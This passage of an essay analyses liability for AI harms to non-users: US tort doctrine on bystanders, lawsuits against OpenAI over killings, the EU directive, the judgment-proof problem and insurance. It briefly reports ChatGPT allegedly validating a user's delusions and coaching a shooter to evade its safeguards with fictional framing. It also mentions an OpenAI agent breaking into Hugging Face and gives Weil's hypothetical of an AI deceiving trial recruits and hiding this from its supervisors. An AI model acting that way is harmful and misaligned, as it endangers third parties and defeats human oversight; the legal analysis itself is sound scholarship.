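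A power to refuse also requires staff to exercise it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed federal release requirement would constrain companies only to the extent that the testing agency had the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to examine, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

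The SAFE AI Act comes closest to that suggestion, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for some unintended actions by their models. The draft is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

If Congress passed the MONITOR or SAFE AI Act, American voters' representatives would have authorized a procedure that allowed a regulator to refuse approval. Whether they had also authorized the risk would depend on the standards. A law that required the regulator to block "unacceptable" dangers without defining them would be as vague as the company frameworks, whereas one that set a maximum yearly chance of a major attack would give voters something specific to accept or reject. Even that law would not give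 people abroad a say, and it could not make Moonshot keep its weights private.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

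## What injured non-users can claim in court

No current American law lets a hospital patient stop the release of an AI model. A patient who is harmed when an attacker uses the model against the hospital can only sue afterwards. The claim would rest mainly on tort law, which covers wrongful injuries and doesn't require a contract between the two sides.

To win a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that the developer had a duty of care towards them, carelessly breached it, and so caused the injury. Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness, but would normally have to prove that the model was a defective product. For a long time, courts reserved both kinds of claim for people who had bought the product.

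### How courts came to protect bystanders

In the English case of Winterbottom v. Wright (1842), a mail-coach driver could not sue the man who had failed to keep the coach in repair, because that man's contract was with the Postmaster General. The driver lacked what lawyers call privity of contract, a direct contractual relationship with the person being sued. New York's highest court dropped the requirement for negligence claims in MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co. (1916), and the other states followed over the next 40 years.

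Strict liability took longer to cover outsiders because it grew out of warranty, a seller's promise to a buyer that the goods are fit for use. In the early 1960s, California's courts began holding manufacturers strictly liable in tort for defective products. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarize the law for judges, endorsed the idea in 1965 but took no position on bystanders. It noted that no court had yet let anyone other than a user or consumer recover under strict liability.

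The California Supreme Court settled the question in that state in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969). In 1962 Sandra Elmore was driving a Rambler station wagon, bought new six weeks earlier, when a man behind her saw sparks, as if metal had hit the road. The Rambler swerved to the wrong side and hit Anna May Waters's car. An engineer concluded that the drive shaft, the tube that carries power to the wheels, had come loose before the crash. Because the car had travelled only 2,751 miles, he blamed loose fastenings or a metal failure, not wear or anything the driver did.

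The trial judge had ended both women's cases without letting the jury decide. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision and held that a bystander could sue both the manufacturer and the dealer under strict liability. The ruling gave Waters a chance to prove her case but did not award her damages.

Justice Raymond Peters reasoned that buyers can at least inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, "whereas the bystander ordinarily has no such opportunities". If the law treated the two differently, he wrote, it should give more protection to bystanders whose injuries were reasonably foreseeable. It did not matter that nobody had promised Waters that the Rambler was safe. Courts had already refused to let manufacturers and dealers limit their liability for defects by contract, so that liability couldn't depend on what the buyer and seller had agreed.

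The New York Court of Appeals reached the same result in *Codling v Paglia* (1973). A four-month-old Chrysler had drifted across the centre line and hit Marcia and Frank Codling's car head-on, and its driver testified that the steering had locked. The jury found that Chrysler had not been negligent, so the Codlings needed strict liability to recover anything from the company. The court upheld their verdicts of $350,000, less the $100,000 that the Chrysler's driver had already paid them.

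Peters's reasoning applies well to non-users of AI, who can neither test a model nor choose its developer. But the Rambler and the Chrysler broke down during ordinary driving, whereas an attacker may use a model that works perfectly. The New York court limited its rule to products used "for the purpose and in the manner normally intended", which probably excludes an extortionist's attack on a hospital. Many courts now ask whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. A victim can prove foreseeability more easily when the developer's tests have measured the model's hacking ability.

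### Rules based on what buyers know

Bystanders can now sue, but some of the rules for deciding whether a product is defective still depend on the buyer. In *Dangerous Products and Injured Bystanders*, Cochran (1993) traces three such rules to warranty law and argues that they can be fair when a buyer sues but make little sense when a bystander does.

Suppose a developer prominently warns customers that its model can break into hospital systems, and they all read and understand the warning. A criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies.

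The consumer expectations test treats a design as defective only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Cochran imagines a power boat built without an expensive stopping mechanism. The manufacturer earns more and the buyer pays less, which is fair enough if only the buyer is at risk. But a swimmer doesn't benefit from the lower price and never had a chance to check the boat. The patient's family would be in the swimmer's position. Their claim would fail because the model did what its customers expected, whatever the family themselves knew.

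Under the inherent characteristics rule, a product is not defective if its danger is part of its nature. The Restatement gave sugar, whiskey, tobacco and butter as examples. Cochran points out that it mentioned whiskey's danger to drinkers but not to other people on the road. To get around this rule, the family would have to show that the developer could have made a safer model. The developer might reply that any model good at repairing software will also be good at attacking it. Moonshot's data cuts for Kimi K3.1 Pro are evidence against this, because they lowered the model's hacking score while keeping general coding tasks in its training. A filter that would have blocked the attack with little disruption to honest users would be better evidence.

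A 1991 study for the American Law Institute defended this rule, arguing that informed buyers are better placed than jurors to decide whether a product is worth its dangers. Cochran agrees that jurors would struggle to weigh the benefits of a whole class of products. But he argues that buyers' judgment is a good guide only when the price includes bystanders' losses, and it doesn't include them if bystanders can't recover those losses.

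The patent danger rule excuses a manufacturer from liability when a product's danger is obvious. In Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co. (1970), an earth-moving machine struck and killed a man, allegedly because its driver could not see well enough behind it. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the rule, reasoning that a buyer's knowledge of the blind spot did not protect the people behind the machine. By 1993 most courts had rejected the rule for both buyers and bystanders, but some had applied it even to bystanders. In a state that still applied it to bystanders, the developer's warning could defeat the family's claim.

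A developer that warns its customers more clearly may therefore weaken a stranger's claim under the consumer expectations and patent danger rules, even if the stranger never sees the warning. The law has since moved partly towards Cochran's position. The 1998 Restatement asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, which lets a court count risks to outsiders. California allows injured people to use either the consumer expectations test or a comparison of risks and benefits. Under the second test, once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

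Cochran goes further, proposing that the makers of dangerous products that much of the population doesn't use should pay injured bystanders even if the product has no defect. His main reason is Fletcher's idea that people may claim compensation for injuries from risks they do not impose in return. The proposal would cover guns that criminals misuse, and a gun maker that had paid a victim could try to recover the money from the criminal. It might also cover AI models, since so many adults never use a chatbot.

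The legal scholars James Henderson and Aaron Twerski argued that courts would not and should not hold manufacturers liable for products that had no defect, and courts have generally continued to require one. In 2005, Congress protected gun makers and dealers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products. It has passed no comparable law for AI developers.

### Waivers, arbitration and assumption of risk

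A developer's terms of service may cap the damages a user can claim, send disputes to private arbitration instead of court, and state that the user accepts certain risks. These terms can seriously weaken a user's claim, though courts do not always enforce them. California courts, for example, generally won't let a company use a waiver to escape liability for gross negligence.

The arbitration clauses and waivers that users accept ordinarily don't bind people who never agreed to them. Arbitration depends on an agreement to give up the right to go to court. In EEOC v. Waffle House (2002), a grill operator had signed an arbitration agreement with the restaurant chain, but the US Supreme Court let a federal agency sue the chain over his dismissal because the agency wasn't a party to that agreement.

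A patient who has never heard of the model has not assumed the risk either, since that defence requires knowing of the danger and choosing to face it. Even a patient who has read about the model in a newspaper has not meaningfully chosen the danger, because the only way to avoid it would be to stay out of hospital.

The law is less clear for the relatives of a user who dies. Their claim may depend on the claim the user would have had, and state courts disagree about whether the user's arbitration agreement binds the relatives. The Texas Supreme Court has held that it does, and the Ohio Supreme Court has held that it does not.

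Victims who use the same model as their attacker may also have to contend with their own contract with the developer. If the nurse who pays for a chatbot is injured when a stranger uses it against her hospital, the developer could point to a clause covering every dispute between them. Disney made a similar argument in 2024 against a man who had sued over his wife's death from an allergic reaction after a meal at the company's Florida resort. It relied partly on terms he had accepted for a trial of its streaming service, but dropped the argument after public criticism, so no court ruled on it. If courts enforced clauses that broadly, the nurse would have less protection than a colleague who had never used the chatbot.

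### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court that December. Press reports described the suit as the first to blame a chatbot for the death of someone other than its user.

About three weeks later, Emily Lyons sued in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's own estate. She alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that Adams was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The two suits make many of the same legal claims, including negligence and strict liability. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing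 of Adams, and the federal case concerns whether it contributed to her son's suicide. OpenAI could try to use its terms of service against Soelberg's estate, but his acceptance of those terms did not waive his mother's claims.

So far, the rulings have been procedural. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped the Adams suit with 11 others in February and paused them all until a coordinating judge could take over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the bank opposed it. The lawyers who requested it said their original cases concerned consumers harmed through using ChatGPT, which does not describe Adams. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue alongside the state one because he doubted the state proceedings would resolve every issue in the federal suit.

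### The Tumbler Ridge shootings

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police about the banned account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The Wall Street Journal found that employees had discussed telling the police and decided against it, according to a Chinese news report summarizing the Journal's account, IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

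Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in federal court in California. They allege negligence, and the survivors and families also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooter. Mother Jones, an American magazine, separately reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get past its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

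OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company counts more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations to seek professional help. IT之家 reports that OpenAI also argues her use of ChatGPT fell by over 90 percent after she complained about a newer version and talked of switching to other AI tools. These figures are compatible with the plaintiffs' allegations, because a count of refusals does not show how ChatGPT responded to the requests it accepted.

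On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the conversations, which OpenAI had wanted to keep sealed. She withheld those about weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems a central issue in the cases, but she ruled only on public access, not on whether the responses were negligent.

### The Florida State University shooting

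On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded others. Phoenix Ikner, a student, has pleaded not guilty to murder, and Florida's attorney general has announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, a manager at a catering company. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026.

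In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Joshi alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs and explained how to use them. She contends that the conversations, taken together, would have led any thinking person to expect an imminent attack, and that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to refuse such discussions and flag them for human review. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and battery.

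Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT appears to have given neutral answers to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. The two sides therefore disagree about both the law and what the conversations revealed. No reported decision in the Adams, Tumbler Ridge or Florida State suits has yet found OpenAI liable or settled whether it owed the victims a duty.

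### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The California Supreme Court recognized an important exception in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), holding that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim of a patient who poses a serious danger. The patient in that case had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her.

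In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI denies that it has this special duty. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, while OpenAI had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025. If only one in 10,000 users wrote something alarming each week, the company would have 70,000 conversations to assess. Reporting them all would overwhelm the police and might deter troubled people from asking for help. The exception, as OpenAI describes it, also requires a threat against a readily identifiable person, but a school shooter may have no particular victim in mind.

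These are good reasons not to require a report for every violent remark. They are weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI had already found the account, judged it dangerous enough to ban and considered calling the police. A court could recognize a duty that begins only once a company's staff have identified a serious threat. But that duty might discourage companies from looking for threats unless the law also required reasonable monitoring.

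A specific warning from a potential victim would strengthen the case for a duty. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account, and the order was temporary, but it protected a non-user before any attack instead of compensating her afterwards.

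The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT made the attacks easier or more likely, so they don't have to rely entirely on a duty to warn. Someone who helps create a danger normally has to take reasonable care even towards strangers, so this argument does not depend on comparing OpenAI to a therapist.

### Whether the crimes were foreseeable

OpenAI argues in the Florida case that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi answers that the pattern of his questions should have been enough to warn the company. Her case is harder than the Tumbler Ridge case, where employees had noticed the danger months before the attack.

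Courts have sometimes found other people's misconduct foreseeable. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who found a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road, and the driver died. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the station should have foreseen that the contest would encourage reckless driving. But the station had urged listeners to hurry, whereas OpenAI did not invite anyone to plan a murder.

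Even if a crime was foreseeable, the plaintiffs must show that ChatGPT helped cause it. If ChatGPT repeated instructions that came with the gun, or that anyone could find with a search engine, it may have added little. Encouraging someone's delusions for months could matter more, because a manual cannot do that. Causation is similar to uplift, except that a court asks about the effect on one attack instead of the average effect on many.

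Aiding and abetting is harder to prove than negligence. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for failing to remove Islamic State accounts. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that liability required conscious and culpable participation in the attack. The court was interpreting an antiterrorism law, but it relied on general principles that other courts may follow. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT answered the shooter directly, while Twitter only carried other people's messages. They would still have to connect those answers to what OpenAI knew.

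### Forum, free speech and immunity

OpenAI also argues that the Tumbler Ridge suits belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the case concerns local policing, mental health care, gun laws and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). But the plaintiffs are challenging decisions made by a California company, and the provincial government has itself chosen to sue in California.

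The choice of court affects what the families could receive, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978 money, or several times that amount today. If the judge accepted OpenAI's argument about where the families should sue, she would still not have decided whether the company owed them anything.

A developer may argue that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Joshi has told the court that OpenAI cannot use this defence to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In May 2025 another federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies on these grounds, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains. AP (2025) noted that she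 had rejected the argument only for now. That case concerned the suicide of a teenage user, but the constitutional question doesn't depend on whether the victim used the chatbot. In Weirum, the California Supreme Court had earlier held that the First Amendment did not protect the radio station from liability for a stranger's death.

Joshi also expects OpenAI to invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. She argues that it doesn't apply because ChatGPT takes an active part in conversations and OpenAI is responsible for creating the information in its answers. The argument is strong for text that a model composes, but it may be weaker when a chatbot merely repeats a web page that someone else wrote.

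### Claims after a cyberattack

The people suing over shootings know who the attacker was or whom the police have accused, and OpenAI holds the conversations. A patient at a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn who launched it or which model the attacker used. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no logs to disclose. The patient must also prove that a delay in treatment caused the injury, which is difficult if the patient was already seriously ill.

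American courts also often deny negligence claims by victims who lost only money, without physical injury or property damage. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), a huge leak had driven thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income through negligence claims. A shop's claim might fail for the same reason if it closed for a week because an attacker had disabled its bank. Even a successful claim may bring victims little if the total damage exceeds what the developer can pay.

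### The EU Product Liability Directive

A directive that the European Union adopted in 2024 removes some of these obstacles for products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, whether or not they used the product themselves. Businesses can't claim under it, so after an attack on a hospital it would help the injured patients but not the hospital.

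Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to its preamble, courts should consider what the public at large may expect, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This is close to the protection Cochran wanted for bystanders. Even if customers were fully informed about a model's hacking skill, that would not settle whether the model was safe enough for everyone else.

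Contracts can't limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person either. The manufacturer also doesn't owe less because a third party's act contributed to the damage, so a developer could not reduce a patient's claim simply by blaming the hacker. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect helped cause the injury. A court might decide that a model with strong filters was safe enough even though one determined criminal got past them.

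Injured people normally can't inspect a model, so the directive allows courts to order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules could help a patient who knows which model the attacker used, but a patient who doesn't know would need another way to find out.

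The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This clearly protects a hobbyist who shares a program, but it is less clear whether it protects a company that publishes a model's weights while selling access to the same model. National governments must write the directive into their own laws, and models already on the market generally remain under the old rules.

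### The SAFE AI Act draft

According to Hashim and colleagues, the liability clause in the draft US SAFE AI Act covers models' unintended actions against third parties. If Congress passed the act, the clause would address third parties directly instead of leaving courts to decide whether they can use rules written for buyers.

The clause's value to non-users would depend on whose intentions count. It seems designed for cases like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent, which OpenAI did not intend. But an extortionist who tells a model to attack a hospital intends the attack, even if the developer does not. If the final text covered only actions that neither the developer nor the user intended, the hospital's patients would still have to rely on ordinary tort law.

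## Whether liability can make a risk legitimate

Suppose the courts settled every open question in the victims' favour and made developers pay for all the harm that attackers do with their models. Liability would then give developers a financial reason to be careful, and it would compensate victims such as a patient injured in an attack on a hospital. A developer might also claim that paying for any harm entitles it to release the model without asking anyone first.

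Even if liability compensates victims and deters harm, it doesn't follow that liability makes a risk legitimate. A burglar who takes a television and leaves its full price has compensated the owner, and a law that made every burglar do this would deter some of them, but the burglar still had no right to take the television.

### Asking first and paying afterwards

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish several ways in which the law protects an entitlement, such as a person's claim to a house or an unbroken leg. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it and pay an amount set by a court or another public body, even if the holder would have asked for more. The holder of an inalienable entitlement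 may not sell it at all. People may not sell themselves into slavery, for example.

Informed consent works like a property rule, because a patient can refuse an operation. Calabresi and Melamed use an invented example to explain why the law sometimes takes away this power to refuse. A tract of land has 1,000 owners, who each value their parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 people in a nearby town would pay $100 each to turn it into a park. The land is worth $8 million to the owners and $10 million to the town, but any owner can hold out for a larger share of the extra $2 million, and the deal may collapse. The town gets its park if it can take the land and pay what a court thinks it is worth. Bargaining is even harder with accidents, because a driver cannot find everyone he might hit and buy their permission in advance. An AI developer has the same difficulty with the people an attacker might harm.

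A liability rule therefore takes the place of consent when asking is impractical, but it doesn't mean that anyone has consented. The landowners have not agreed to sell just because the town has paid them, and a patient has not agreed to an attack just because a court will award damages. The town may take the land because the public has decided to protect the owners' claims in this weaker way.

Private people can't decide for themselves to replace a property rule with a liability rule. Calabresi and Melamed discuss a student's question about why the law doesn't just charge a thief the value of the goods. If it did, thieves could turn property rules into liability rules whenever they liked, and nobody would know whether the goods were worth more to the thief than to the owner. Criminal law therefore adds a penalty. The thief could have negotiated, because he knew what he wanted and who owned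 it, whereas a driver can't negotiate beforehand because he doesn't know whom he will hit.

A developer is more like the driver. But its promise to pay for harm does not settle whether the law should let it release its model on those terms, as it lets people drive, or forbid the release. Calabresi and Melamed think a ban can be better when an activity would injure so many people that nobody would be willing to pay for all the harm.

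The pollution case Boomer v. Atlantic Cement (1970) illustrates the disagreement. Neighbours of a cement plant near Albany, New York, complained of dirt, smoke and vibration, and the state's highest court agreed that the plant was a nuisance. But the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, so the court let it keep running if the company paid the neighbours permanent damages, which the trial court had put at $185,000. Judge Matthew Jasen dissented, calling this "licensing a continuing wrong". Even so, the neighbours knew who was harming them, argued their case before a judge, and had a claim to payment for the pollution. Non-users of AI usually have none of these advantages when a developer releases a model.

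### Nozick's reasons for forbidding some harms

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks why a society should forbid any act if the person who does it fully compensates the victim. One of his reasons is fear. If strangers were free to break people's arms as long as they paid compensation, everyone would be afraid, including people who expected full payment. An attacker could compensate his own victim for the fear as well as the injury. But people who were afraid and never attacked could not claim compensation from anyone, because the general permission caused their fear, not a particular attacker.

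Nozick's argument about fear applies more to AI risks that many people would fear, such as an engineered virus, than to those few people worry about, such as a leaked address. He is more willing to allow harms that people don't dread, especially when identifying the victims beforehand would cost too much.

Nozick also points out that compensation gives victims a worse deal than a voluntary sale would. If the landowners each receive exactly $8,000, they gain nothing, and the townspeople keep the whole $2 million. People who can refuse can bargain for a share of the gain. Under a liability rule, a developer could earn billions from a model and owe victims only compensation for their losses. It would owe nothing to people it endangered but did not harm.

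Money also cannot fully compensate for some harms, such as death. The argument that paying afterwards makes a risk legitimate assumes full compensation, so it fails for the most serious harms.

### Enterprise liability

Defenders of enterprise liability reply that making the people who profit from a risk pay for it is still fairer than leaving the loss with the victim. Gregory Keating, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, argues that an enterprise should pay for the accidents characteristic of its activity and spread the cost among those who benefit, such as its owners and customers. An enterprise may do nothing wrong by taking a reasonable risk, but it would do wrong by keeping the gains and leaving a few strangers with the losses.

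In Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, and the waves damaged the dock by driving the ship against it. The state's supreme court thought the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage. Payment was a condition of using someone else's dock, but the storm justified using it. If the crew had rammed the dock for no good reason, paying $500 would not have made that acceptable.

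Enterprise liability likewise settles who should pay for a reasonable risk, but not which risks are reasonable. Keating argues that when a risk could kill people, enterprises should reduce it as far as they feasibly can, as well as paying for the harm, even if some precautions cost more than they save.

American law already applies strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of using dynamite near a neighbour and keeping a pet tiger. People who do either must pay for any injuries that result, even if they took reasonable care, and Weil thinks frontier AI development deserves similar treatment. Cochran recommends applying the same precedents to dangerous products because those precedents developed from injuries to bystanders rather than promises to buyers.

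Enterprise liability looks cheap in the invented country described earlier. At $10 million per life, 3.4 expected deaths a year cost $34 million, or 34 cents for each of the 100 million users. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict enterprise liability could greatly increase what people pay to insure against injury, perhaps by more than the added safety is worth to them. This is less of a concern for non-users to the extent that people pay for the insurance through the price of the product, which non-users don't buy.

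But the bill would not arrive in yearly instalments. After an attack that killed 34,000 people, it would be $340 billion.

### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay everything it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this weakens deterrence as well as compensation. A company can't lose more than it has, so a company worth $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

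Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion. Its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping an attacker cause $2 trillion in harm, and the developer could eliminate that risk for $1 billion a year.

| | For society | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack happens | $2 trillion | $200 billion |
| Expected loss a year | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $1 billion | $1 billion |
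| Net effect of taking it | Gains $1 billion | Loses $0.8 billion |

The precaution is worth twice what it costs, but a developer that considers only its own money will decline it. In general, if a company spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), the harm is L and the company's assets are A, society does best when the company minimizes

x + p(x) × L

but a company facing strict liability, if it is neither cautious nor reckless with its money, minimizes

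x + p(x) × A

and so takes too little care when A is much smaller than L. This developer would need to be worth $1 trillion before the precaution paid for itself. The calculation assumes that every victim sues and wins, so better courts would not solve the problem.

Shavell shows that a negligence rule can deter such companies better than strict liability. Suppose another precaution costs $150 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the developer would decline it because it would save only $100 million in expected payments. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing after an attack if courts considered the precaution reasonable. The developer would take it because it would save the full $200 million in expected payments. But victims of an attack would then receive nothing from the developer, whereas strict liability would give them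 some compensation.

The judgment-proof problem can also lead companies to start activities they should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. An AI developer might similarly release a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits.

Trout (2025) asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* which AI companies could pay an unexpected $20 billion judgment. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed new money from investors. The companies' finances change quickly, but $20 billion is only one hundredth of the harm in the hypothetical attack.

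### When victims can't sue or collect

A developer could easily pay for each of the scattered hospital attacks described earlier, but the victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. If victims win only one case in five, the developer pays for only a fifth of the harm and has too little reason to prevent such attacks. Liability may therefore fail for large disasters because the developer can't pay, and for small attacks because victims can't trace them to the developer.

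Liability may not cover every harm that results from releasing an open-weight model. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it published a model's weights and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. But the release might instead help Chinese developers catch up, which might lead OpenAI to rush the release of a harmful model. Weil sees no plausible claim against Meta for that harm and suggests that some direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

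Liability is also harder to enforce against foreign developers. An American court could order a company such as Moonshot to pay, but the victims might collect little if the company had few assets in the United States. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments. Such treaties would not help much if a government built the model, because governments are often immune from suit and officials respond more to politics than to damages.

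After the worst disasters, there might be no working court to hear a claim. A developer that expected this would have no reason to fear a judgment.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation. Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. If the accident could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss.

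In Weil's example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 in harm. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

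The same approach could apply to deliberate attacks. If an extortionist used a model to shut down one hospital by a method that would have worked on a thousand, the damages could reflect the larger danger.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that the proposal would require a major change in the law and that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. In the drug example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, while the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation are likely to be constitutional. Trout adds that smaller accidents related to the catastrophe may be hard to find, that juries' estimates of the larger risk would vary widely, and that companies might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in research.

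Weil accepts that these risks would be difficult to estimate, but replies that regulators also have to estimate them, at least implicitly. A jury would know more, because it would have seen how the system failed. That is a good reply to the complaint about guesswork, though a regulator could also learn from accidents and wouldn't have to wait for a lawsuit.

The proposal also depends on near misses happening often enough. In the invented case, liability leaves out $1.8 billion of the expected harm each year. If a near miss happened once every 20 years on average, punitive damages of $36 billion each time would make up the difference. If one happened once a century, the damages would have to be $180 billion, nearly everything the developer owns. If one happened only once every 200 years, the developer could not pay the damages, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

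A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed this was a problem and wanted the damages to depend on how closely the two risks are correlated.

Even if the scheme deterred perfectly, the $2 billion in compensation would go only to 100 people in a drug trial. Everyone else who had faced the trillion-dollar risk would receive nothing, and nobody would have asked for their consent.

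### Compulsory insurance

Drivers in most American states must carry liability insurance, partly because many of them could not pay for a serious accident. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers the same remedy for companies. In the invented case, a fair premium for $2 trillion of cover would be $2 billion a year. If the insurer could verify that the developer had taken the $1 billion precaution, it would not need to charge a premium, so taking the precaution would save the developer $1 billion overall. If the insurer couldn't verify this, it would charge $2 billion either way, and the developer would have no financial reason to take the precaution. Shavell adds that insurance requirements can exclude companies with few assets even when their activities are worthwhile.

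But no insurer could sell this policy. Trout estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion in commercial cover, and all American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion in surplus. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the usual conditions for insuring a risk, including random losses, a limit on the largest possible loss, and a premium acceptable to both sides. Losses from a catastrophe that spreads through thousands of computer systems at once may have no clear limit.

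Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that insurance would do little to help the largest developers pay damages, but thinks it could make them more careful. The companies that move fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and they would have to pay a premium before anything went wrong. He proposes an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

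In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) cites the nuclear industry, where one mutual insurer requires its members to join an organization that inspects plants. When managers at one company ignored the organization's warnings, it told the company's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs.

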